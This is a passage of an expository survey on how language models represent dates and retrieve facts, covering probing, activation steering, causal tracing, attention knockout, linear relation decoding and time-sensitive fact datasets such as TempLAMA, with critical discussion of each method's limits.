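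They used partial least squares, which looks for a small number of directions, called components, that are enough to predict the target. The first component is the direction along which the activations covary most with the stated years. The method removes what this component accounts for, looks for the next one in what remains, and repeats this as often as the researcher wants. The more familiar principal component analysis picks the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not that variation is related to birth years.

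The sample was 1,000 well-known people from Wikidata. The activations came from the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through Llama-2-13B, and each activation vector had 5,120 entries. Seven components were enough to predict the years with an R² of 0.91. Shuffling the years among the people or replacing the activations with random vectors removed the effect.

For the intervention, Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama-2-13B "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and pushed its activations along one component at a time. Without a push, the model correctly answers 1902. In the table, 1 and −1 are the largest pushes they tried in each direction.

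| Size of push | Stated birth year, component 1 | Stated birth year, component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

Component 5 moved the answer more regularly than component 1, although component 1 covaries most with the years. Component 6 had little effect in either direction. So how well a component predicts the year doesn't reliably indicate how well it changes the model's answer.

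The researchers summarised such sequences with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger push always goes with a later year. Component 5 scored 0.98 for Popper, and the average for birth years across 100 people left out of the fitting was 0.84. Because the correlation measures only order, a sequence that rose steadily from 1902 to 1912 would score as well as one that rose to 2012. The result therefore doesn't mean that a researcher can choose a year and make the model state it. The steps can also be very uneven, as when a modest push raised the stated population of Zittau, a small German town, from 40,000 to 1.3 billion.

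The interventions also changed more than one vector, covering five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens, including the token after the name, which in these questions is often "born" or "die". Because "In what year" comes before the name, the activations at "Popper" could already reflect a question about a year. Some of the effect may therefore come from how the model prepares to answer with a year rather than from what it has stored about Popper.

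### Side effects on other answers

Heinzerling and Inui found that shifting activations along the birth-year direction also changed the model's answer about when the person died. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the stated year of death was 0.68.

They suspect that generic number ranges cause such side effects. That would explain this one, because pushing along one shared scale would change many answers at once. But a person's birth and death dates are also related. If the model now treats Popper as born in 1957, it should also give him a later death date, so the side effect would be a reasonable inference.

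The figure of 0.68 fits both explanations, but the results for other properties suggest that a shared scale causes at least part of the effect. In Llama-2-13B, side effects averaged 0.58 over all pairs of different properties, while intended effects averaged 0.85. Few of these pairs are as closely related as birth and death. Someone's birth year, for example, has no obvious connection to a longitude. In Llama-2-7B, side effects averaged 0.53 and intended effects only 0.65, so its directions were hardly specific to one property.

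Measuring the gap between the two dates would be a better test. If the model infers a new year of death, moving the birth year 30 years later should also move the death year about 30 years later and keep the lifespan plausible. A shared scale could make both years later without preserving the gap. Rank correlations can't distinguish between these two explanations. Benchmarks such as RAVEL, which test whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, have the same problem when the attributes depend on each other.

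### Why a good probe can find a useless direction

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared directions that predict a birth year with one they trained to change it. They used 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and the prompt "{name} was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They took the activations from the last token of the name in layer 8 of Llama-2-7B.

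To test a direction, they took two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They measured each person's activation along the direction, then replaced the 1920s value with the 1980s value and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its prediction should move towards 8. They summarised the prediction as an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The intervention loss is the squared difference between this average and the decade digit of the person whose value was used as the replacement.

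They got one direction from ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, and another from ridge regression. They got a third from distributed alignment search, which starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step to make the swap work as well as possible, regardless of how well the direction predicts birth years.

| Method | Squared error in predicting the birth year | Intervention loss | Variance of activations along the direction | Angle to the direction from distributed alignment search |
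|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In the second column, an error of 1 is what always predicting the average would score. Ordinary least squares predicted birth years best, but intervening with its direction gave the same loss as not intervening. The direction that worked best in the swap was the worst at predicting birth years.

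The reason lies in how regression chooses its weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the activations in terms of their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The weight on each component then depends on that component alone:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the component and the birth year in the sample, σ² is the variance of the component, and *n* is the number of people. Now take a component that has nothing to do with birth years. In a finite sample its covariance won't be exactly zero. It will typically be about σσ<sub>f</sub>/√n, where σ<sub>f</sub> is the standard deviation of the birth years. Without a penalty, λ is 0, and the typical size of the weight is

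$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma\,\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

This grows as σ shrinks. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero along with σ.

Two invented components can illustrate the size of the effect under the study's settings: 8,000 people, birth years scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and a ridge penalty of 10,000. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.5 with birth years, and the other has a standard deviation of 0.01 and only a chance covariance of typical size.

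| | Component with real information | Component with chance covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with birth year | 1 | 0.00011 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Weight with the ridge penalty | 0.19 | 0.00009 |

The penalty reduces the ratio of the irrelevant component's weight to the useful one's from more than four to about one two-thousandth.

Each of these irrelevant components adds little to the prediction, but there are thousands of them. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 people, ordinary least squares should explain about half of the variation in birth years in the sample it was fitted to, even if the activations were random noise. Emneby and colleagues fitted and tested their probes on the same people, so the unpenalised probe's low prediction error may partly reflect overfitting.

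In their one check with separate data, they fitted the probes on 80% of the people and tested them on the other 20%. The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28, so the ridge probe predicted birth years better for new names. An ordinary test on new data would have revealed the problem in Llama. This part of the study is therefore mainly an example of overfitting, and only weak evidence that a probe can be accurate on new data and still useless for intervention.

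The study's other experiment gives better evidence for that. It used a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the correct prediction after any intervention is known exactly. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe was still more accurate than the ridge probe, with a squared error of 0.0004 compared with 0.005, but pushing along its directions had almost no effect on the model's output.

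The swap in Llama may have failed because it was so small. People's activations differ very little along the unpenalised direction, so replacing one person's value with another's hardly changes the activation. A much larger push might have changed the answer, but it could also have affected the model in ways that don't occur in normal use, where the model only receives the small differences. The researchers also ran distributed alignment search within the 100 components that carried the most weight in the unpenalised probe, and found no direction there that had a real effect.

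The ridge result is more encouraging. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26.3° between directions found by such different methods is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the researchers chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, so they did not find the direction by decoding alone. Gurnee and Tegmark chose their penalty by how well the probe predicted held-out items, which protects against overfitting but does not test whether the model uses the direction.

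Even the best direction gave only partial control. The square root of the intervention loss was 3.7 decades without intervention, 2.7 with the ridge direction and 2.5 with distributed alignment search. The researchers trained and tested these interventions on the same data, so results on new names could be somewhat worse. One direction in one layer evidently carries part of what Llama-2-7B uses to state a birth decade, and much of the rest must be elsewhere.

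### Curves, and the layers where a change still matters

Part of the rest may lie in other directions at the same place. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) looked for a curve instead of a straight line in Llama-2-7B's activations, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. An ordinary probe predicts the year itself. Modell's method also searches for other smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict, such as one that is high in the 1980s and low in the decades before and after. A linear probe can pick out the 1980s in this way if the years lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, but not if they lie on a straight line.

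In every layer, the function that the activations predicted best was almost the same as the year. Several other functions were also predictable, though less so, and together they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. After Modell rotated the five best-predicted functions so that each stood for a narrower period, their R² values on new works were between 0.34 and 0.44.

Modell then used the curve to change the model's answers. For each of 1,400 works, Modell added the vector for a target year to the activation at the last token of the title and measured how much probability the model gave to years within two of the target. This raised the probability of those years, by an amount that varied with the layer and the target year. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, dropped sharply after layer 15, and was gone by layer 20. Emneby and colleagues also found that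 their swaps worked best in layer 8.

The effect of changing the activation declines even though the date remains just as easy to decode in the later layers. Modell's probes and those of Gurnee and Tegmark improved through the first half of the model and then levelled off. Barenholtz decoded years of death in Llama-2-7B best from layer 24, well past the point where changing the activation at the title had stopped affecting release dates. Presumably the model has by then copied the relevant information to later tokens, so the date is still present at the title but no longer affects the answer. A researcher who chose the layer where the probe worked best could easily intervene too late to change the answer.

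### Years as numbers and years as digits

The term "year direction" suggests that the model represents a date as a quantity, with 1865 slightly further along than 1864. But the model has to output the year as tokens, and it may represent the digits separately. The years 1899 and 1900 are close together as quantities but differ in three of their four digits.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes in arithmetic. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had a single incorrect digit, often not the last one. When the correct answer was 833, for example, the errors were more like 633 or 823, whereas one would expect mostly close answers, such as 831 or 834, if the model handled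 numbers as imprecise quantities.

They then fitted probes to the activations for numbers up to 2,000. Each probe predicted one digit as a point on a circle:

$$t \mapsto \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

where *t* is the digit. The ten digits are evenly spaced around the circle, with 9 next to 0. On numbers left out of the fitting, these probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circle for the whole number was right about 1% of the time or less, and reading the number in other bases mostly gave less than 20%. The tokenizer does not explain this, because the two models split numbers differently.

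To test whether Llama 3 uses these digits, Levy and Geva gave it sums such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7 in 375 should turn it into a 2 and produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable intervention along a straight line produced the exact number less than 1% of the time. The digits clearly affect the answer, but the success rate is low, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

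This leaves it unclear what a "birth-year direction" represents. Emneby and colleagues included only people born in the twentieth century and measured only the decade digit. Within one century, a later year almost always has the same or a higher decade digit, so their direction could represent the year, the digit or both. Comparing people born in 1899 and 1901 would help separate these possibilities, because the years are close but the decade digit drops from 9 to 0.

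Such directions may also not be specific to dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions for the year in prompts of the form "In [year], there", where the year affects the tense of what follows. In early layers, swapping in the values from four-digit numbers that were not dates still had the intended effect more than 90% of the time. The directions in those layers therefore seem to represent any number that looks like a year, whatever it refers to.

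Both this study and Levy and Geva's used numbers written in the prompt. "The American Civil War ended in the year" contains no digits, and the activation at "War" has to help produce a year that the model has not yet written. The model could hold an approximate date there and work out the digits at a later token, or it could already hold the digits there. Wrong answers might help distinguish these possibilities, since an approximate date should lead to errors close to 1865, such as 1864 or 1867, and a mistake in one digit to errors such as 1835 or 1965.

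## Tracing how a name in the prompt leads to an answer

Modell found that in Llama-2-7B, changing the activation at a song title affects the predicted release date much less after about layer 15, presumably because the model has already copied the relevant information to a later token. Researchers trace this movement by restoring activations, blocking attention between tokens and measuring what each component adds to the final logits. They have mostly studied facts such as places and occupations rather than years.

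### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which uses the same three runs as other activation patching but corrupts the name with random noise instead of swapping in another name. After a clean run on "The American Civil War ended in the year", the researcher adds noise to the vectors for "American", "Civil" and "War" before they enter the first layer. The noise is three times the normal variation among token vectors, which obscures most of the information about which war the prompt names, so the probability of "1865" falls. The restored run uses the same noise but resets one activation, such as the residual stream at "War" after layer 15, to its clean value.

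The total effect (TE) is how much probability the noise removes. The indirect effect (IE) of an activation is how much of it comes back when the researcher restores that activation:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. The table gives the largest average indirect effects.

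| What the researchers restored | Token | Layers | Indirect effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs | Last subject token | Ten, around 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs | Last subject token | Ten | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs | Final position | Ten, around 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The 8.0 comes from a restored probability of 16.5% in the paper's appendix. The same appendix gives 15.0% for the residual stream, which would make the effect in the first row 6.5 points instead of 8.7. The shares add up to more than 100% because the activations depend on each other. For example, restoring the residual stream at "War" also gives later attention heads better information to copy.

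A large effect at the final position is unsurprising, since the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the last subject token was the new finding, because at that point in a prompt like this one, the model has not yet processed the words that specify which fact about the war to give.

Meng and colleagues then checked whether the MLPs were responsible. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token but kept the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. The low-layer states evidently matter because later MLPs use them. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce the same loss of effect.

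From this they concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the result to the final position. They also tested the idea in a different way, by editing the weights of one such MLP.

The averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. In a typical prompt, restoring the best run of ten MLPs brought the probability back to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. No single place in the network did better than 15.0% on average, so the best place must differ from prompt to prompt. Some of the 23.6% is also luck, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. In the prompt about the manufacturer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. The model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame", which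 looks more like guessing from a French title than recalling a fact about her.

### What the choice of corruption changes

Causal tracing needs strong noise. When Meng and colleagues used noise only as large as the normal variation among token vectors, the total effect was too small to divide up. Other kinds of strong noise gave similar patterns with smaller effects.

Swapping the name for another one makes a bigger difference. With noise, Zhang and Nanda reproduced the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. When they instead replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, and made similar swaps in other prompts, the peak no longer stood out. They don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. Noise removes all information about the subject, including that it is a famous building, while a swap removes only what distinguishes two famous buildings. If the MLPs supply both kinds of information,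 one would expect a smaller effect with a swap.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise also disrupts the model comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small must identify which of two people received something. Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, their attention pattern was the same with the two names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

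The way of measuring the answer also affects which token appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token and divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle tokens of the name:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used to corrupt the prompt and the effect was measured by logit difference, the middle subject tokens had a larger effect than the last one. Part of this effect may come from the first layers, where restoring a token mostly gives back that part of the name. Still, the claim that the last subject token is decisive holds much more clearly for probabilities than for logit differences.

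Restoring several layers together also affects the result. Meng and colleagues restored runs of ten because single MLPs had negligible effects. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring such runs gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as summing the single-layer effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In both cases, the peak is an effect of the whole run rather than of the layer at its centre.

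The relative importance of attention and MLPs also differs between models. In the larger GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues found a bigger role for attention in the first few layers at the last subject token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention at that token contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. The evidence that MLPs contribute most there is therefore strongest for GPT-2 and models built like it.

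### Attention knockout and the three-stage account

Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not when the information in them reaches the final position. Geva and colleagues studied this with attention knockout. An attention head gives each token it can read a weight, and copies more from tokens with larger weights. For the final position *N*, the weights are

$$A_N = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_N K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_N\right)$$

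where *q*<sub>N</sub> is a vector computed at the final position, *K* holds one vector for each token, and *d*<sub>h</sub> is the length of these vectors. *M*<sub>N</sub> is normally zero for every token the head may read. If the researcher sets its entry for "War" to −∞, softmax turns the weight for "War" into zero and the head can't copy anything from there.

Geva and colleagues blocked all attention heads in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the model's correct answer fell. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. These are relative drops, so a 60% drop would be, for example, from 0.50 to 0.20.

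In their account, a model would complete the Civil War prompt in three stages. In the early layers, the vector at "War" gathers attributes of the war. Information about the relation, "ended in the year", reaches the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then use that information to extract the answer from the vector at "War".

To test whether the subject's vector gathers attributes, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. Leaving out common words, they measured what share of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The top tokens for the Roman Republic included "Rome", "Augustus" and "Caesar". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by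 less than 30%.

This measure counts anything related to the subject, whether or not it answers a question. For example, the top tokens for Chromecast in GPT-J included "2016", which would be the wrong answer to a prompt about its launch year, because Google launched the device in 2013.

For the extraction stage, the researchers applied the logit lens to what each layer's attention adds at the final position. In 68.2% of queries, at least one layer's attention output had the model's eventual answer as its top token. For MLP outputs, the figure was only 31.3%. The heads seem to do more than pass on the strongest token at the subject, because the answer ranked about 1,000th there on average, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Extraction also depends on the gathering stage. When the researchers gave the later layers an early version of the subject's vector, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

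Attention heads, and not only MLPs, may hold at least some of the association between a name and an answer. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head directly linked a token of the name to the answer.

Blocking all attention from the final position to the name still left an extraction rate of 30.2%. The information may have reached the final position through another token, such as "ended", which can attend to "War". Geva and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leakage and blocked several layers at once to reduce it. Some answers may also have come from prompt bias, in which case blocking the name would not change them.

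### Answers as sums of partial contributions

In the three-stage account, a head looks up one attribute in response to one question. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found something less selective, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They used direct logit attribution, which relies on the fact that the final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added to it. Apart from a normalisation step, the logit of a token *o* is therefore also a sum:

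$$\text{logit}(o) = u_o \cdot x_N^{0} + \sum_{\ell} u_o \cdot a_N^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell} u_o \cdot m_N^{\ell}$$

Here *u*<sub>o</sub> is the unembedding vector for *o*, *x*<sub>N</sub><sup>0</sup> is the input to the first layer at the final position, and *a* and *m* are the attention and MLP outputs at that position. Each term is what one layer adds directly to the logit. Chughtai and colleagues split the attention terms further, by head and by the token each head reads from.

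This let them sort heads by their source of information. They called a head a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer came from the subject as from the relation, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

Subject heads often raised the logits of answers unrelated to the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the logit of "basketball". Relation heads raised many answers of the requested type, such as countries, without favouring the right one. When the researchers patched the main relation heads to test whether they depended on the subject, performance did not fall on average. Mixed heads had both effects. Much like relation heads, the MLPs at the final position raised many answers of the right type.

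The right answer ends up with the highest logit because several contributions raise it, even if each of them raises some other answer more. Softmax then turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability, so also raising some wrong answers does little harm.

Dates are a harder case for this account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model adds these amounts to the logits after "The American Civil War ended in the year", and that each year is one token:

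| Possible next token | From the name | From "in the year" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1861 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lincoln | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1945 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The name alone would give "Lincoln" and the relation alone would give "1945", while their sum favours years connected with the Civil War. But the sum can't choose between 1861 and 1865, because both are years connected with this war, so some component has to connect "ended" with "American Civil War" more specifically. This problem came up less in the examples Chughtai and colleagues used, such as sports and countries, because a player usually has one sport and a monument is usually in one country.

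Two of their results could explain how a model selects the right year. Some subject heads depended on the relation indirectly, because it affected which tokens they attended to, and information about the subject had already spread to the relation's tokens, where mixed heads could read it. Comparing "began" and "ended" prompts would show whether these effects are strong enough. The dataset was small and hand-written, and an answer counted as correct if it was anywhere in the top ten.

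### Relations that one linear map can approximate

If heads extract an attribute from the subject's vector, the extraction might be a simple operation. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation could replace it. The map multiplies the subject's vector *s* by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

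$$f_r(s) = W_r\, s + b_r$$

"Capital of" would have one *W*<sub>r</sub> and *b*<sub>r</sub>, and "year of ending" would have another pair. The researcher passes the result to the model's unembedding and takes the top token. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the map's faithfulness as the share of subjects for which this token is correct. Hernandez and colleagues instead compared the token with the model's own prediction, because they wanted to imitate the model's computation.

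Faithfulness varied widely between relations. For chief executives of companies, none of the methods exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. The model evidently had this information but did not retrieve it in a way that a linear map could copy. Maps that started from the subject's first-layer vector also did poorly, so the early layers must process the subject before a linear map can succeed, as the three-stage account predicts.

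A high faithfulness score can also be misleading. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and warns that the score can rise just because the model and the map keep producing the same default token. For example, in a model such as Qwen, a map for the birth years of American presidents could score 100% by always producing "1" as the first token.

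A linear probe for birth years also doesn't show whether the model itself computes the year linearly from the subject's vector. The probe only has to produce a number, while a relation map has to produce a vector that the model turns into the right token. In principle, a linear probe could read the year easily from the subject's vector even if the model uses a nonlinear computation to produce the digits.

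### Sorting completions before tracing them

Meng et al. and Geva et al. kept only correct answers and treated them as recall. Saynova et al.'s PrISM method instead sorts a model's completions into four groups and traces each group separately. The table gives examples and numbers for GPT-2 XL.

| Group | Example | Criteria | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | Wikipedia sentence that doesn't continue with a capital letter or number | 1,000 |
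| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | Obscure subject; the answer appears for only one rewording | 3,282 |
| Heuristics | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | Invented name; the answer appears for at least five rewordings and matches one surface cue | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | Well-known subject; correct answer for at least five rewordings; no surface cue found | 1,322 |

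An answer "appears" for a rewording if it is among the model's top three. The researchers looked for three surface cues. Two came from Poerner and colleagues' filters: an answer that overlaps with the name, and a name typical of the predicted place. For the third, they replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and tested whether the model still tended to give the same answer.

The seven relations included birthplace, citizenship and capitals, but no dates. Even so, when the researchers replaced a band's name with "it" in prompts such as "was formed in", GPT-2 XL mostly predicted years instead of the places they were looking for. For a study of war dates, a similar check would replace "The American Civil War" with "The war" and see which years the model predicts when the prompt doesn't identify the war.

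Saynova and colleagues then applied causal tracing and attention knockout to each group. They divided the indirect effects by the probability lost to the noise to make confident and unconfident answers easier to compare. The last two columns give the largest relative drops in probability from blocking attention to the subject or to the other tokens.

| Group | Where causal tracing found the main effect | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
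|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLPs at the last subject token | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the final position | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No clear peak | About 0% | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | Late layers at the final position | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues described, which supports their view of what the middle MLPs do when a model actually recalls a fact. Causal tracing in Llama 2 7B and 13B led to the same conclusions.

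For heuristics, the evidence that late MLPs matter comes from the logit lens rather than causal tracing. The final answer was often the top token in the output of a late MLP at the final position. Causal tracing may not have shown this because it corrupts only the subject. If the model predicts "Canada" from the words "has a citizenship of", adding noise to the name barely affects the prediction, which leaves little for a restored activation to recover.

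The low figure of 15% for exact recall fits poorly with the three-stage account, since Geva and colleagues had found drops of 35 to 45% from blocking the other tokens. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier figure averaged over recall and guesswork. But exact recall can still depend on the relation. A person's birthplace, citizenship and place of death are often in the same country, so a subject head may produce the right answer from the name alone. A prompt about the year a war ended should depend more on the relation, because the war also has a starting year.

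Mixing the groups hides most of these differences. When Saynova and colleagues averaged the results for 330 exact recalls, 340 heuristic completions and 330 guesses, they again found a peak at the middle MLPs of the last subject token, even though two thirds of the completions came from groups without that peak. As a hypothetical example, if restoring those MLPs recovered 30% of the lost probability for exact recall and 3% for the other groups, the average would still be about 12%. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the typical completion has this peak.

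Averages of raw probabilities, like those of Meng and colleagues, give even more weight to confident answers. Restoring an activation can normally add no more than 5 points to a completion that starts with a probability of 5%, but it can add much more to one that starts at 80%. Saynova and colleagues also suspect that confidence explains why exact recall dominated their mixture. They classed only 478 of the 1,209 queries from Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 XL sample as likely exact recall, and could not check whether even those were guesses because the dataset had only one wording per fact.

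The comparison between groups has weaknesses too. The 1,322 exact recalls come from only 191 facts. The groups also differ in more than the mechanism they are supposed to represent. Exact recalls concern well-known subjects and are all correct, guesses concern obscure subjects and may be wrong, and the names in the heuristics group are invented. Within each group, the results also changed with the probability of the answer, so some of the difference between groups may reflect the model's confidence. Still, a small neural network could identify the group from GPT-2 XL's causal-tracing results with 72% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

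### When the relation and the name take effect

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested the order of events in newer models by moving whole activations between prompts. The study used eight kinds of prompt, including "The capital of France is", "The official language of France is" and "The past tense of walk is". Agarwal calls the item that varies, such as France or "walk", the "entity". In each test, Agarwal replaced the activation at the final position of one prompt with the one from another prompt at the same layer, and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

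To test the relation, Agarwal copied an activation from the language prompt for France into the capital prompt for France. If the model answers "French", the copied activation has changed which relation the model uses. To test the entity, Agarwal copied an activation from the capital prompt for Japan, which should change "Paris" to "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every other layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where a transfer succeeds more than 40% of the time, provided that it also does so at the next tested layer.

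| Model | Number of layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap | Gap with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The relation came first in all four models and at all four thresholds from 20% to 50%. The size of the gap is less certain, because it shrank by four to eight layers when the threshold rose from 40% to 50%.

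The copied activation in the relation test comes from a prompt whose answer is "French", so it could be carrying the answer instead of the question. Agarwal therefore also copied from the language prompt for Japan into the capital prompt for France. An output of "French" would mean that the model had applied the copied question to France, and "Japanese" would mean that it had copied the answer. At the best layer for each model, the model applied the copied question to the receiving prompt's country in 79 to 86% of cases and copied the answer in at most 11%. In later layers, the copied answer was the more common result. The middle layers at the final position evidently carry something like "give the language", which the model can apply to a country from another prompt.

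The same test could show whether a model distinguishes the beginning of a war from its end. A researcher would copy the final activation from "The Crimean War began in the year 18" into "The American Civil War ended in the year 18". The answer should change from 65 to 61 if the activation carries the relation "began", change to 53 if it carries the Crimean War's answer, and stay at 65 if it carries only that a year should come next.

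Agarwal also compared copying the activation at the name with copying the one at the final position. In the early layers, replacing France's activation with Japan's at the name changed the answer 90 to 100% of the time, while copying at the final position changed it about 2% of the time. In the late layers, copying at the final position worked 88 to 97% of the time and copying at the name 2 to 4%. The information that determines the answer can therefore be present at the name long before the final position controls the answer.

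The order agrees with that of Geva and colleagues, whose attention knockout showed that the final position needs information from other tokens at certain layers. Agarwal's transfers show that a single activation at the final position can be enough to change the question in the middle layers and the answer in later layers. They don't show which heads or MLPs carry out either step. The late transfer also doesn't show that the name itself has reached the final position, because the copied vector may already contain "Tokyo". Activations from unrelated prompts also replaced the answer more than 90% of the time in the late layers, as one would expect if those activations already contained an answer.

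Agarwal's prompts always mention the relation before the entity. When the model processes "France" in "The capital of France is", it has already processed "capital" and could compute "Paris" at that token. Copying the activation at "Japan" might then transfer "Tokyo" instead of general knowledge about Japan. The word order could also help the relation reach the final position first, although Geva and colleagues found the same sequence with different word orders. Prompts that put the name first, such as "The American Civil War ended in the year", would make it easier to distinguish knowledge of the subject from the answer.

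## Prompts in which the year selects the fact

A date can also be part of the prompt. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with "Real Madrid", and the same sentence with 2020 should continue with "Juventus". The subject and relation are the same in both, so the model has to use the year to choose between two facts it may recall equally well. The two sentences form a minimal pair, which lets researchers isolate the effect of the year.

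### A dataset of facts that change

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, built TempLAMA, a dataset of facts that change over time, from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata. They looked for subjects whose answer for some relation had changed, such as players who had moved to another club, and kept the nine relations with the most such subjects. They wrote a template for each relation, filled in the 1,000 most frequent subjects, and made a separate query for every year in which an answer held. This gave 50,310 queries covering 11 years.

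TempLAMA stores the year separately from the sentence, so researchers can choose whether to include it in the prompt. Dhingra and colleagues trained two versions of T5, a Google model that fills gaps in a text, on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018. They put the year in front of every text for one version, as in "year: 2014", and left it out for the other, which therefore had to give the same answer for every year.

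On queries about 2010 to 2018, the version with years scored 29.6 and the version without them scored 28.1, on a 0 to 100 scale of word overlap with the correct answers. The gap is small, probably because many answers hold for several years, and a model that always names a player's best-known club will often be right. A correct answer for one year is therefore weak evidence that the model used the year, and correct answers for two years in which the player had different clubs are much better evidence.

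### Attention heads for dated facts

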